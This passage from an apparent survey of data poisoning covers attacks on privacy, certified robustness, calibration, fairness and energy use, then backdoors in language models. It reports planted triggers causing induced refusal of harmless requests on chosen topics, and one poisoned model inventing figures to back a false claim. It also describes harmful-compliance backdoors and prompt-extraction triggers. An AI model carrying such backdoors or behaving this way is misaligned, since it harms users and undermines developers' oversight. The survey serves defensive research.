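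Neither attack is strictly data poisoning, because the attacker changes the model directly. But Panda and colleagues showed in 2024 that poisoned pretraining data can also make a language model leak personal information from the data it is later fine-tuned on. *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (2025) describes how victims can also be exposed by merging a tampered model with their own.

### Recent attacks on language models

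Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied a malicious user who contributes conversations to a fine-tuning set and wants to recover other users' questions. The attacker submits ordinary questions with answers. For each question, the attacker adds an example in which the prompt asks for a question on the same topic and the response is the original question. The model learns to answer such requests with questions from its training data, including other people's.

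With 50 poisoned examples alongside 5,040 genuine ones, the share of other users' mathematics questions that the attacker recovered almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84% for Qwen2.5-14B. The gain varied widely, and on the same questions Llama-3.1-8B went only from 2.31% to 2.77% with 100 poisoned examples. The best filter tested found 39% of the poisoned examples, which are hard to detect because they look like normal contributions.

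The attacker in *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) wants a specific secret, such as the number that follows "SSN number for Alice is", and adds copies of the sentence with random wrong numbers. Each copy begins with a few tokens chosen so that training on it makes the wrong number less likely after the plain sentence. Training on the genuine record still makes the true number more likely.

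With 100 poisoned examples per secret, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 assigned a probability above 50% to 98 of 100 secrets. Without poisoning, it assigned none of them a probability as high as 10%. The attack needs a lot of poisoned data, 10,000 examples for 100 secrets, and the researchers trained the model for 20 passes through the data, which probably encouraged memorisation.

### What differential privacy limits

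Differential privacy is a guarantee about a training algorithm. If two training sets differ in one record, the probability of any outcome with one set is at most e^ε times its probability with the other, plus a tiny allowance δ. This holds for every training set, including a poisoned one, so no number of mislabelled copies can make a record's presence more visible than ε allows. For membership inference, it follows that:

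> true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and ignoring δ, an ε of 1 limits the true-positive rate to 0.27%. With an ε of 8, the limit is above 100%, so it has no effect.

Developers often accept a large ε because they expect much less leakage in practice than the bound permits. Feng and Tramèr found that a tampered pretrained model can leak almost as much as the bound allows, so a large ε is unsafe when the developer doesn't trust the source of the model.

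In Chen and colleagues' test with VGG-16, differentially private training with an ε of about 3 reduced the wrong-label attack's AUC from 0.90 to 0.53, but also lowered accuracy from 78% to 69%. A standard penalty on large weights reduced the AUC just as much and kept accuracy at 80%, but it doesn't guarantee protection against a better attack.

Al Mamun and colleagues' results do not support their claim that their attack can bypass differential privacy if the attacker compares the model's loss on candidate numbers instead of asking it to produce the secret. The secret ranked first only when the noise added in training was so small that ε was infinite, so there was no privacy guarantee to bypass. At an ε of 10, it ranked in the top 100 but not the top 50, even though the attacker in this test controlled the loss function as well as the poison. The noise also made the model much worse at predicting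 ordinary text.

Differential privacy does not guarantee protection against property inference, because it hides the effect of any one record, and the share of negative e-mails depends on thousands of records.

### Why an average-case audit understates the risk

A developer can estimate leakage by planting random test records in the training data, or by running a membership attack on a sample of real records and averaging the results. Both methods measure the risk to typical records in the current data, but an attacker can change which records are typical by poisoning the data.

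Tramèr and colleagues tested this on the 5% of CIFAR-10 images that were hardest to attack without poison. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rate for these images was 0.1%, no better than guessing. Adding four mislabelled copies of each image to the training data raised it to 43%. A developer who audited the clean model would have concluded that these images were safe. Poison made little difference to the most exposed 5%, whose rate was already 73%. An audit that plants outliers therefore better estimates what a poisoning attacker could achieve against anyone.

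Poisoning can also mislead auditors who use membership tests to check whether a model trained on a particular text. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) poisoned language models' training data so that these tests misclassified chosen texts, performing well below random guessing. This attack discredits the evidence of what a model trained on, which is the opposite of making the model leak that data.

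### Does leaking a confidential prompt count?

Many companies give their deployed chatbots confidential instructions in a prompt. An attacker could poison the training data so that the model repeats this prompt after a trigger, as researchers have done in pretraining experiments. This leak fits the broad definition of a privacy violation from 2011.

However, the attack does not fit Tramèr and colleagues' game, which requires the secret z to be in the training set. The company may write the prompt months after training ends, so the model's parameters contain no information about it. Differential privacy does not protect the prompt, and an audit of memorised training data would not find the problem. The company can stop the leak by keeping secrets out of the prompt, but this would not help a patient whose record the model has already memorised.

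Prompt leakage is therefore better classed as a backdoor whose payload is copying text from the input. Furukawa and Oprea's attack also teaches a model to repeat text, but that text comes from other users' training records, so it belongs with the privacy attacks. But if the company later fine-tunes a model on chat logs that include the prompt, the prompt becomes a training record, and extracting it from the new model's parameters is an attack on the privacy of training data.

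## Poisoning robustness, calibration and explanations instead of accuracy

Developers usually accept a model if it is accurate enough on test data. Accuracy measures only how often the predicted label is right, not how confident the model was, how small a change to the input would have altered the label, or how much electricity the prediction took. An attacker can damage one of these other properties, and the model may still pass the test.

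With R for a measure of the property, the attacker's problem is:

> choose D_p to make R(θ′) as bad as possible,
> while the accuracy of θ′ stays about the same.

In these attacks, the target damage is the change in robustness, calibration or explanations, and any loss of accuracy is collateral damage. Some attackers do not explicitly require the model to stay accurate, so accuracy sometimes falls too.

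### Certified robustness

Tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image can make an accurate classifier get it wrong. Randomised smoothing guarantees that changes below a certain size have no effect. The system adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. No change smaller than the certified radius r can then alter the result:

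> r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ at 0.5, the radius is 1.16 if the two probabilities are 99% and 1%, but only 0.42 if they are 80% and 20%, even though the predicted label is the same in both cases.

In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) try to shrink this radius for one class. The attacker adds faint noise to training images of that class and leaves their labels correct. The attacker chooses the noise to minimise the average radius on clean images of the class, counting misclassified images as zero.

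The attacker has to plan for a developer who trains for robustness. Poison designed for ordinary training cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 ship images from 93% to 0.4% under that training. When the victim added random noise to the training images, the same poison lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

Suppose, for example, that two equally large classes lie on a line and the classifier puts its boundary halfway between their averages. If the attacker moves every training example of the left-hand class further left by ε, the boundary moves left by ε/2. Genuine examples of that class have not moved, so the boundary is now closer to them, though most are still on the correct side. Moving half of that class's training examples by 2ε has the same effect.

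The table gives results for the digit 8 in MNIST (σ = 0.5) and for ships in CIFAR-10 (σ = 0.25). MACER is a training method that directly maximises the radius, and SmoothAdv is a form of adversarial training.

| Target class | Training method | Average radius, clean → poisoned | Accuracy on the class, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 8 | Random noise | 1.48 → 0.73 | 99.2% → 90.7% |
| Digit 8 | MACER | 1.48 → 0.69 | 98.6% → 84.4% |
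| Digit 8 | SmoothAdv | 1.41 → 1.04 | 99.2% → 93.8% |
| Ships | Random noise | 0.52 → 0.06 | 85.8% → 26.8% |
| Ships | MACER | 0.59 → 0.38 | 83.8% → 72.4% |
| Ships | SmoothAdv | 0.50 → 0.27 | 78.8% → 55.8% |

Accuracy on the target class fell every time, partly because the attacker's objective rewards errors as well as small radii. The fourth row shows an attack on accuracy as much as on robustness, while the first is closer to the stated goal. In that row the radius halved, but the loss of 8.5 points on the 8s would lower overall accuracy by less than one point if the other nine digits were unaffected.

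### Adversarial training

Adversarial training offers no formal guarantee, but it makes models harder to fool in practice. Researchers measure the benefit as robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still gets right after someone has altered each one as harmfully as possible within a limit ε. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, describe an attacker who wants to lower it:

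> choose D_p to maximise the average over (x, y) of max loss(x + δ, y; θ′), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A stability attack exploits the difference between a few strong features and many weak ones. Suppose each weak feature points towards the correct label with an average strength of 1, and someone who alters an image can shift any feature by 2. A weak feature can then end up at −1, pointing towards the wrong label. Adversarial training exposes the model to such shifts, so the model learns to ignore weak features.

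The attacker strengthens every weak feature in the training images by 2, from 1 to 3. Adversarial training can lower these features only to 1, so they still look reliable and the model learns to use them. In a clean test image they have their natural strength of 1, and an opponent can lower them by 2, to −1.

To make such images, the researchers changed each colour value by at most 8 out of 255, in the direction that lowered the loss of a slightly robust model. They then adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on these images, with the usual limit of 8.

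| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy, clean → poisoned | Robust accuracy, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.2% → 88.1% | 47.0% → 35.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.2% → 62.2% | 24.3% → 18.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 94.0% → 96.1% | 50.5% → 35.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 49.3% → 55.9% | 18.5% → 12.5% |

Ordinary accuracy rose because weak features help on unaltered images, so a developer who looked only at that number would think the training had gone unusually well. A developer who uses adversarial training will probably measure robust accuracy too, which would expose the problem unless the test images came from the same altered collection. In that case, the model would probably look robust.

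The attack needs control of most of the training set. When Tao and colleagues altered only 20% of the images, robust accuracy on a somewhat weaker test was 50.6%, the same as without poison. It fell to 41.5% with 90% of the images altered and 37.6% with all of them altered. They have in mind an organisation that releases its data for others to examine but doesn't want competitors to build a robust model from it.

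A developer can also undo the damage by training against larger changes. Doubling the limit is always enough, because any image within ε of the clean original is within 2ε of the poisoned version. In the CIFAR-10 test, raising the limit from 8 to 14 brought robust accuracy back to 48.6% but lowered ordinary accuracy to 80.0%.

### Confidence and prediction sets

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The expected calibration error measures the mismatch by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, with more weight on fuller bins. A model that is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident has an error of zero. If its confidence drops to 60% on every input but its predicted labels stay the same, the error rises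 to 30 percentage points. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) produced severe miscalibration of this kind by altering the inputs to trained models. A poisoner can pursue the same goal through the training data.

The clearest experiment concerns conformal prediction, which expresses uncertainty as a set of possible labels. The developer holds back labelled calibration examples and scores how badly each example's correct label fits the model's prediction. They then set a threshold that 90% of these scores fall below. For a new input, the system returns every label that scores below the threshold, and this set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time on average. A doctor might trust a set with one diagnosis and look more closely at a patient whose set has four.

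In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) changed the size of these sets for chosen inputs. With C(x) for the set and 1[…] equal to 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, an attacker who wants the model to seem less certain solves:

> choose D_p to maximise Σ ( |C(x)| + 1[predicted label = y] + 1[y is in C(x)] ), summed over the target inputs

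The last two terms keep the attack hidden. To make the model overconfident, the attacker shrinks the sets instead. A set's size changes only in whole labels, so the researchers replaced it with a smooth measure of how far each label's score is from those of the calibration examples. They then chose poison that pushed training toward the attacker's goal, much like Geiping and colleagues' gradient matching.

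The attacker had similar data to the victim's but did not know the victim's model or training set. With 2% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, the average set for target inputs shrank by 48%, from 2.0 labels to just over one, the smallest useful size. Random noise in place of the optimised poison shrank sets by less than 32%, so some of the effect does not require optimisation. Against a faster version of the attack, the best of three defences reduced the shrinkage only from 46% to 34%.

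Predicted labels mostly stayed the same, and the sets contained the correct label about as often as before. The second result is unsurprising because the 90% guarantee holds for any model, however bad, as long as the calibration examples are clean and resemble future inputs. The guarantee is also an average over all inputs, so a developer who checks only that average can miss a group for which the sets are too small.

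Shrinking a set from two labels to one helps the doctor when the remaining label is correct, but can endanger the patient when it is wrong, because the doctor no longer sees a second label as a reason to look again. Attacks that enlarge the sets do more obvious harm by wasting the doctor's time.

If the attacker can also poison the calibration examples, the guarantee fails. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) restores a version of it by training classifiers on separate parts of the training data and calibrating on separate subsets of the calibration data. A label enters the final prediction set only if most of the individual prediction sets contain it.

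### Inputs the model should decline

A classifier may also receive inputs unlike anything in its training data, such as a holiday photograph sent to a system that reads X-rays. A well-designed system notices its own low confidence and declines to answer. Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulating Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks via Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning*, describe an attacker who wants it to accept one such input, t. With H for the entropy of the model's predicted probabilities, which is highest when all labels are equally likely, the goal amounts to:

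> choose D_p to minimise H(t; θ′)

The poisoned examples have correct labels but make the model falsely confident about inputs near t. The researchers tested the attack on image collections and on a detector of COVID-19 misinformation, and report that overall performance did not suffer. An ordinary accuracy test cannot reveal this attack, because t has no correct label and the test set contains no inputs like it.

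Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, did the opposite with a backdoor in language models. When a trigger appears in a multiple-choice question, the model spreads its probability almost evenly over the options but still gives its original answer slightly more than the others. They fine-tuned four models on 2,000 questions, half of them with the trigger. On new questions, the attack succeeded every time for three models and 97.2% of the time for the fourth. This is a low bar, since any increase in uncertainty counted as success. On medical questions, the success rate for one model, Mistral-7B, fell to 57.2%.

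### Changing a decision by deleting records

The result of a Bayesian analysis is a posterior, a probability distribution over the unknown quantities given the data. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) shows how an attacker can steer the posterior towards a distribution of their choice only by deleting and duplicating real records. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) lets the attacker target a single feature of the posterior. In a simulated regression, the attack increased the variance of one estimate more than tenfold but hardly changed its mean.

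They also targeted a decision. A regulator uses radon measurements from 919 Minnesota homes to decide whether a new home in Lake County needs work to reduce radon, a radioactive gas. The work costs $2,000, and the regulator orders it if the expected health cost of doing nothing is higher. With the full data, that cost is about $2,188. A developer who wants to avoid the work deletes the data from seven homes, all in other counties, and the expected cost drops to $1,976.

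The deletions lowered both the predicted radon level in Lake County and the uncertainty around it because the model estimates some quantities jointly for all counties. The model predicts the logarithm of the radon level, but health costs grow with the level itself, so unusually high levels weigh heavily in the expected cost. Lower uncertainty makes those levels less likely, which reduces the expected cost.

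Seven homes are 0.76% of the data, but the attacker knew all the data, the model and the regulator's costs. The researchers also picked a county where the decision was already close. Deleting someone else's records may also be difficult. An attacker might use the right to be forgotten, which lets people ask a company to remove their data's influence from a model. *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (2025) studies malicious requests of this kind that change a model's uncertainty without changing its predicted labels. It cites only four earlier papers on the security of uncertainty estimates.

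### Explanations

People also use models to learn which factors matter. A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes with one variable. For N rows of data, and a value z of variable c, it plots:

> PD(z) = (1/N) Σ f(row i, with variable c set to z)

For example, to find the predicted risk of heart disease at 60, the analyst sets everyone's age to 60, keeps their other details unchanged and averages the model's predictions.

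The formula contains both a model, f, and a dataset, and an attacker can change the second without touching the first. This is the kind of attack in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning* (2021). The attacker looks for a dataset whose plot comes as close as possible to a chosen curve:

> choose X′ to minimise Σ (PD(z; X′) − chosen curve(z))², summed over the values z

This attack involves no training, so it isn't training-data poisoning in the sense used so far, and it cannot change the model's accuracy. Suppose a model predicts that risk rises by two points per decade of age for smokers and not at all for others. If half the people in the dataset smoke, the plotted curve rises by one point per decade. If the attacker substitutes a dataset in which 5% smoke, the curve rises by a tenth of a point per decade, and age looks almost irrelevant. The attack depends on interactions between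 variables. If smoking added a fixed amount to the risk at every age, changing the share of smokers would move the whole curve up or down without changing its slope.

An attacker who changes the training data alters f itself. In a regression, the explanation is often just a coefficient, and Naveiro and colleagues attacked one estimated from 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse. In the full data, frequent flooding was associated with more zinc in the soil, with a coefficient of 0.42 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.66). A regulator might cite this result to restrict building. After the attacker deleted 20 samples, the coefficient fell to 0.05 (95% interval −0.21 to 0.30).

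The deleted samples were not the obvious outliers. Deleting the 20 samples that, judged one at a time, most strongly supported a flooding effect moved the coefficient much less than the attack did. Attacks in this setting can also cause collateral damage by changing other coefficients. In the simulated regression, where two variables were strongly correlated, pushing one coefficient from about 2 to 0 also moved the other from −0.8 to 0.7.

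Feature attributions, which score how much each part of an input contributed to one prediction, are vulnerable to both kinds of attack. Some methods compare the input with a set of background examples, which an attacker could replace. An attacker who poisons the training data instead would choose D_p to bring the attributions of θ′ close to a chosen pattern while keeping the predictions the same. The explanation may then be perfectly faithful to the poisoned model. The adversarially trained models above came to rely on weak features, and a good attribution method should show this.

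### Fairness

Fairness has several competing definitions. Demographic parity asks whether two groups receive favourable decisions equally often, and equalised odds asks whether they have the same rates of false positives and false negatives. An attacker can choose either gap as the property to enlarge:

> choose D_p to maximise loss(θ′) + λ · gap(θ′)

A larger λ puts more weight on unfairness than on general errors.

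Unlike a subpopulation attack, this doesn't have to make the model less accurate for one group than for another. For example, suppose a model assesses two groups of 1,000 loan applicants, and 500 people in each group would repay. If it makes 100 mistakes in each group, it is 90% accurate for both. But if its mistakes in the first group are all loans to people who wouldn't repay, and its mistakes in the second are all refusals of people who would, it approves 600 people in the first group and only 400 in the second. A developer who compared the model's accuracy on the two groups would find no difference.

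*Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) introduced a gradient-based attack that creates such disparities. It worked both when the attacker had full access to the model and when the attacker optimised the poison on a substitute model. *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (2020) compares two methods. The influence attack, also gradient-based, damages fairness more and lets the attacker control the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, but it can be slow. The anchoring attack is subtler but doesn't let the attacker control that trade-off.

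Rose and colleagues point out that this research mainly targets classifiers trained to satisfy a fairness criterion. Developers of such classifiers presumably measure fairness before release, so an attacker cannot assume that nobody will check. But training enforces the criterion on the poisoned data, and a model that treats the groups equally on that data may not do so on real applicants. *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (2021) combines attacks on accuracy and fairness in one framework, and classifies them as indiscriminate because they do not target particular test examples.

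### Energy use

Many units in a neural network output zero for a given input, and some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. Sponge poisoning removes this saving. With P for the examples the attacker controls and E for an estimate of how many outputs are not zero, training now minimises:

> loss(D, θ) − λ · E(P, θ)

The first term preserves accuracy, and the second increases the network's computation. A phone running the network would drain its battery faster and respond more slowly. Making a language model write needlessly long answers also wastes computation, but it changes what the user sees.

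*Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022) measures energy as a share of what the chip would use if it skipped no operations. A poisoned ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 had 90.9% accuracy and an energy share of 92.2%. The researchers tried to repair the model by training it further with the sign of λ reversed, which cut the energy share to 77.0% and left accuracy at 90.4%. The same repair cut the energy share of a ResNet-18 trained on CelebA from 97.8% to 56.4% and barely changed its accuracy. These gaps may overstate the attack's effect, because the repair rewards zeros and ordinary training does not. The repair also took about as much computation as training a new model, so a victim could just as well do that instead.

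### How much the attacker has to control

Sponge poisoning arguably hardly counts as data poisoning, because it requires changing how the model is trained. In *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023), training updates the model normally on clean examples but applies a different rule to the attacker's examples. An attacker who can only upload pictures cannot change that rule. The language-model backdoor in *Uncertainty is Fragile* has the same limitation, since the attacker runs the fine-tuning with a special loss function.

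Both attacks suit the dishonest contractor described by Gu and colleagues in *BadNets*. A model's owner can have similar motives. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) shows that an owner can make a model artificially uncertain about a chosen group of inputs while keeping every label correct. The owner can then use that uncertainty as a reason to turn people away, and the model will still pass an accuracy audit.

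Other attacks use only data but need a lot of it. Tao and colleagues altered the whole training set, and Mehra and colleagues targeted a class that makes up about a tenth of the data. Few outsiders could do either, though a dataset's publisher could. Laboratory results may also overstate how well attacks work. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) found in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that the success of poisoning and backdoor attacks depended heavily on the test setup and might not carry over to realistic conditions. They studied attacks that cause wrong predictions, but there is no obvious reason to expect attacks on other properties to be more reliable.

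The objection is weaker against the conformal prediction attack, which needed 2% of the training images and no access to the victim's model or training code. But its target inputs were ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and the attacker had a good substitute for the victim's data.

Developers can catch several of these attacks by measuring the targeted property on clean data. This is straightforward for robust accuracy, approval rates or energy use if they have a trusted model for comparison. It is much harder to test whether the model declines the inputs it should, because developers would have to guess which strange input the attacker chose.

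## From wrong labels to unwanted behaviour: goals for models that generate text

A classifier's input normally has one correct label, so an attacker can define a goal as making the classifier give a wrong one. A language model asked to recommend a printer or summarise a news story can give many acceptable answers. If it recommends HP, nobody can tell from that answer alone whether an attacker has trained it to recommend HP every time.

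Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, built an attack that uses this freedom. Their summarisation model writes a positive summary of any article that mentions a chosen name. The summary still covers the article and scores about as well as before on the standard measure, which counts the words and phrases it shares with a summary written by a person. The model therefore does both the developer's task and the attacker's. The researchers point out that a classifier with one correct label per input cannot do this, because it cannot be right and also give a different answer from an unpoisoned model.

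### Specifying a behaviour

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) examined 65 papers and found that much of their vocabulary came from work on classifiers. In that work, an attack is often called "targeted" if the attacker wants a particular wrong label and "untargeted" if any wrong label will do. The sections above instead use "targeted" to refer to the choice of inputs. Fendley and colleagues argue that the classifier definitions do not cover every attack on a model that writes text, since an attacker may want to change one word or the message of the whole answer.

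They use the term "poison behaviour" for the change in output that the attacker wants on the affected inputs, and divide it into two types. A concrete task is a fixed operation on the output, such as inserting a certain word. A meta-task, a term they take from Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, is a property that the output must have, such as containing an insult. Let φ be a function that scores an output from 0 (the property is absent) to 1 (fully present). For a model f:

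> attack success rate = average of φ(f(x)) over prompts x in the target distribution

The backdoor success rate for classifiers is the special case where φ is 1 for the attacker's label and 0 for any other.

A complete goal therefore includes a behaviour, the prompts on which it should appear and a way to judge whether it did. A text search can find a brand name, but judging whether a summary flatters a politician takes a person or another model, and either can make mistakes. A clean model also shows many of these behaviours some of the time. If a judge rates 30% of a clean model's summaries as flattering and 40% of a poisoned model's, the target damage is the difference, 10 percentage points.

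*PoisonForge* shows how detailed such a specification can be. In one version of its attack, the model must insert a fixed string, such as "Guatemala". In another, it can insert the name of any Central American country, so it has to learn a category instead of memorising a word. The benchmark also sets how often the item must appear (once or five times) and how long the answer should be (100, 500 or 1,000 words).

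An attacker who works only through data also needs examples of the behaviour. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov saw this as a major obstacle because somebody would have to write a positive summary for every article, so they changed the training procedure instead. Two years later, *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) used another language model to write the poisoned responses. Its attacks aim for "a qualitative change in model behavior" without changing benchmark scores, and it measures the success of each attack differently.

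### Four goals in one experiment

Studies of different goals usually differ in their models, data and budgets too, which makes the goals hard to compare. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, put four goals through the same training process:

1. Take 100 billion tokens from the Dolma collection.
2. Insert poisoned documents at random positions until they make up 0.1% of the tokens, or about 100 million.
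3. Pretrain models with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters from scratch, separately for each goal.
4. Post-train each model on clean data for helpfulness and safety, with supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training.
5. Compare the result with an unpoisoned model. The researchers call an attack persistent if it still has a measurable effect at this point.

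The attacker controls only the poisoned documents. The attacker writes these as chats between a user and an assistant, but does not know which markers the developer will use to separate the speakers. The researchers therefore used the chat formats of five other models, none of which matched the developer's.

| Goal | Trigger | Measure | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Share of responses with a perplexity above 100 | Up to 100% of prompts with the trigger |
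| Repeat the prompt (context extraction) | Yes | Share of the prompt that reappears in order | More leakage than a hand-written attack, except in the smallest model |
| Prefer a chosen product or a false fact | None | Share of comparisons in which the attacker's answer is the more probable one | Consistent shift towards the attacker's answers |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | Share of responses that a safety classifier rates as unsafe | No consistent difference from unpoisoned models |

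**Gibberish.** A backdoor can make a model produce gibberish when a trigger appears in its input. Gibberish has high perplexity, which means that a judge model, here a version of Llama 3, predicts the text poorly. At a perplexity above 100, the judge assigns a typical token a probability of less than 1%. Without the trigger, poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean ones. The researchers suggest that a publisher might want this backdoor, because putting the trigger on its own web pages would stop a chatbot from using them in an answer.

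**Context extraction.** The hand-written attack is a prompt that asks a clean model to reveal its instructions. The backdoor's advantage over this attack grew when the attacker could request several responses and keep the best. Larger models were more vulnerable, whereas size had no clear effect for the other three goals.

For the comparison attack, the researchers chose 50 pairs of products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 false comparisons, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Mount Everest. They wrote 50 questions about each pair, put 40 in the poisoned data and kept ten for testing, so the test covers new wordings but no new pairs. The 4,000 training questions had to fill 100 million tokens, so each one presumably appeared hundreds of times.

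The measure compares the probabilities of two prewritten answers, so it can detect a shift even if the model would never write the false claim. But at least one model, the 7-billion-parameter one, did write a false claim after post-training. It answered that Texas is smaller than California and made up areas for both states to support this.

A follow-up, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), suggests that such a shift can be small by the time a model reaches users. It reused three of the product pairs on models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. With 0.1% poison, pretrained models preferred the attacker's product 19 to 21 percentage points more often than clean models did. After supervised fine-tuning, the gap was 7.4 points for the smallest model and 2.6 for the largest. The 2.6-point gap could be chance, since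 each pair had only 20 test questions. The two studies used different post-training data, so their results don't contradict each other, but an effect that the first study would call "persistent" can be very weak.

### Why the models did not comply with harmful requests

To teach the fourth behaviour, the researchers wrote chats in which a user adds the trigger to a harmful question and the assistant answers it. After post-training, the trigger did not make the models measurably less safe, but it changed their responses a great deal. Asked for a xenophobic speech, for example, the largest model began as if to comply and then repeated a meaningless phrase.

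A safety classifier is unlikely to rate such a response as unsafe. If the goal had been to disrupt the model's answers, the same response would have counted as a success. The trigger therefore still caused unusual behaviour after post-training, though not the behaviour the attacker wanted.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models had trained on too little data to be capable of writing a coherent answer to a harmful request. Their model with 7 billion parameters averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 63% for a fully trained version. Producing random characters or copying a prompt is much easier. They think a more capable model with enough poisoned data might learn to answer harmful requests.

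The content of the post-training data may also explain the result. The data included safe responses to harmful questions, which directly oppose this backdoor, but presumably nothing that discouraged gibberish after a trigger. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. A more capable model would write better harmful answers, but it might also learn more from the safety data.

The form of the poison may also matter. Hu and colleagues, who planted backdoors in agents through pretraining data, compared example chats with ordinary documents that state the backdoor's rule as a fact. Backdoors planted with the documents survived post-training much better. One possible reason is that clean chats overwrite a learned response pattern more easily than a learned fact. Hu and colleagues did not test compliance with harmful requests, but their result leaves open whether a different kind of poison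 would have worked for Zhang and colleagues.

Hubinger and colleagues had earlier found that backdoors can survive safety training, but they planted the backdoors by fine-tuning finished models on large amounts of malicious data. That gives an attacker far more control than poisoning a few web pages would.

### Smaller budgets and other limits

Zhang and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poison, but only for gibberish, their most effective attack. They pretrained every model again with 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001% poison. The results at 0.01% were similar to those at 0.1%, and the attack still clearly worked at 0.001%, or about a million tokens. They did not repeat this for the other goals because of the cost of pretraining, so the 0.001% figure does not show how much poison it takes to change a model's preferences or extract its prompt.

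Gibberish is also unusually convenient to study, which is partly why Souly and colleagues chose it for their experiments with a fixed number of documents. They could measure it during pretraining, while testing compliance with harmful requests usually requires a model that has already learned to follow instructions. They also tested a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German, because shifting the output in a chosen direction might allow more harmful attacks than collapsing it into gibberish.

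Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, about 5% of a full training run. The smallest model got roughly 166 tokens per parameter, but the largest got only 14, below the usual guideline of 20. Differences between model sizes may therefore partly reflect how thoroughly each model was trained. Souly and colleagues mention this limitation when they call the evidence on whether backdoors survive post-training inconclusive.

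The researchers inserted the poison directly into the training data, so they did not test whether a developer's filters would have removed it. That probably depends on the attacker's goal. Zhang and colleagues expect most filters to miss the product comparisons and repeated prompts because they are ordinary English, but a filter for unlikely text might catch gibberish, and one for toxic content might catch some of the harmful answers. Graf and colleagues tested the practice of having a language model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed the gibberish and the repeated prompts but kept about two-thirds of the false or biased claims.

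### Trigger, reach and victims

The main behavioural objectives differ in whether the attacker needs a trigger, whether the change is local (limited to certain prompts) or global (possible on almost any prompt), and who is harmed. The table lists the objectives from the experiment and several others. Content injection puts chosen material, such as a brand name, into answers. Induced refusal makes a model decline harmless requests, and *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) limits the refusals to chosen topics, which an attacker could use for censorship. The last column lists the most likely victims.

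| Objective | Trigger | Local or global | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Yes | Local | Users who need an answer; the developer |
| Context extraction | Yes | Local | The developer whose instructions leak; users whose data are in the prompt |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Yes | Local | Third parties |
| Agent action, such as running a command | Yes: a rare string or an ordinary file path | Local | The user whose computer the agent controls |
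| Spin on a person or company | A name that occurs naturally | Local | Readers; rivals of whoever benefits |
| Refusal on chosen topics | None beyond the topic | Local | Users who ask about the topic; people the refusals disadvantage |
| Belief steering | None | Local in topic, but affects every user who asks | Users; makers of rival products |
| Content injection | None | Global | Users; the developer |
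| General induced refusal | None | Global | Users; the developer |

Zhang and colleagues call belief steering global because it needs no trigger and can affect any user. But a model that has learned to prefer HP printers may behave normally on every other subject. The attack therefore resembles a subpopulation attack whose target distribution is questions that compare HP with Epson. A developer could find the preference without knowing a trigger, but would have to ask about printers.

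Compliance with harmful requests fits the older categories poorly because the person who types the trigger gets the answer they want. For such cases, NIST adds "misuse enablement" to availability, integrity and privacy as a fourth attacker objective for generative AI. It means deliberately getting around the owner's restrictions on how a system is used. A model that gives competent instructions for a crime has lost none of its ability to answer questions, but Graf and colleagues instead group compliance with harmful requests and gibberish together as ways to degrade a model.

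The same behaviour can also harm different victims. A publisher that uses the gibberish trigger to protect its articles mainly harms the company whose chatbot tries to use them. If a competitor hides the same trigger in documents that a hospital's assistant has to read, the doctors don't get their answers and patients may suffer.

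## Content injection and belief steering

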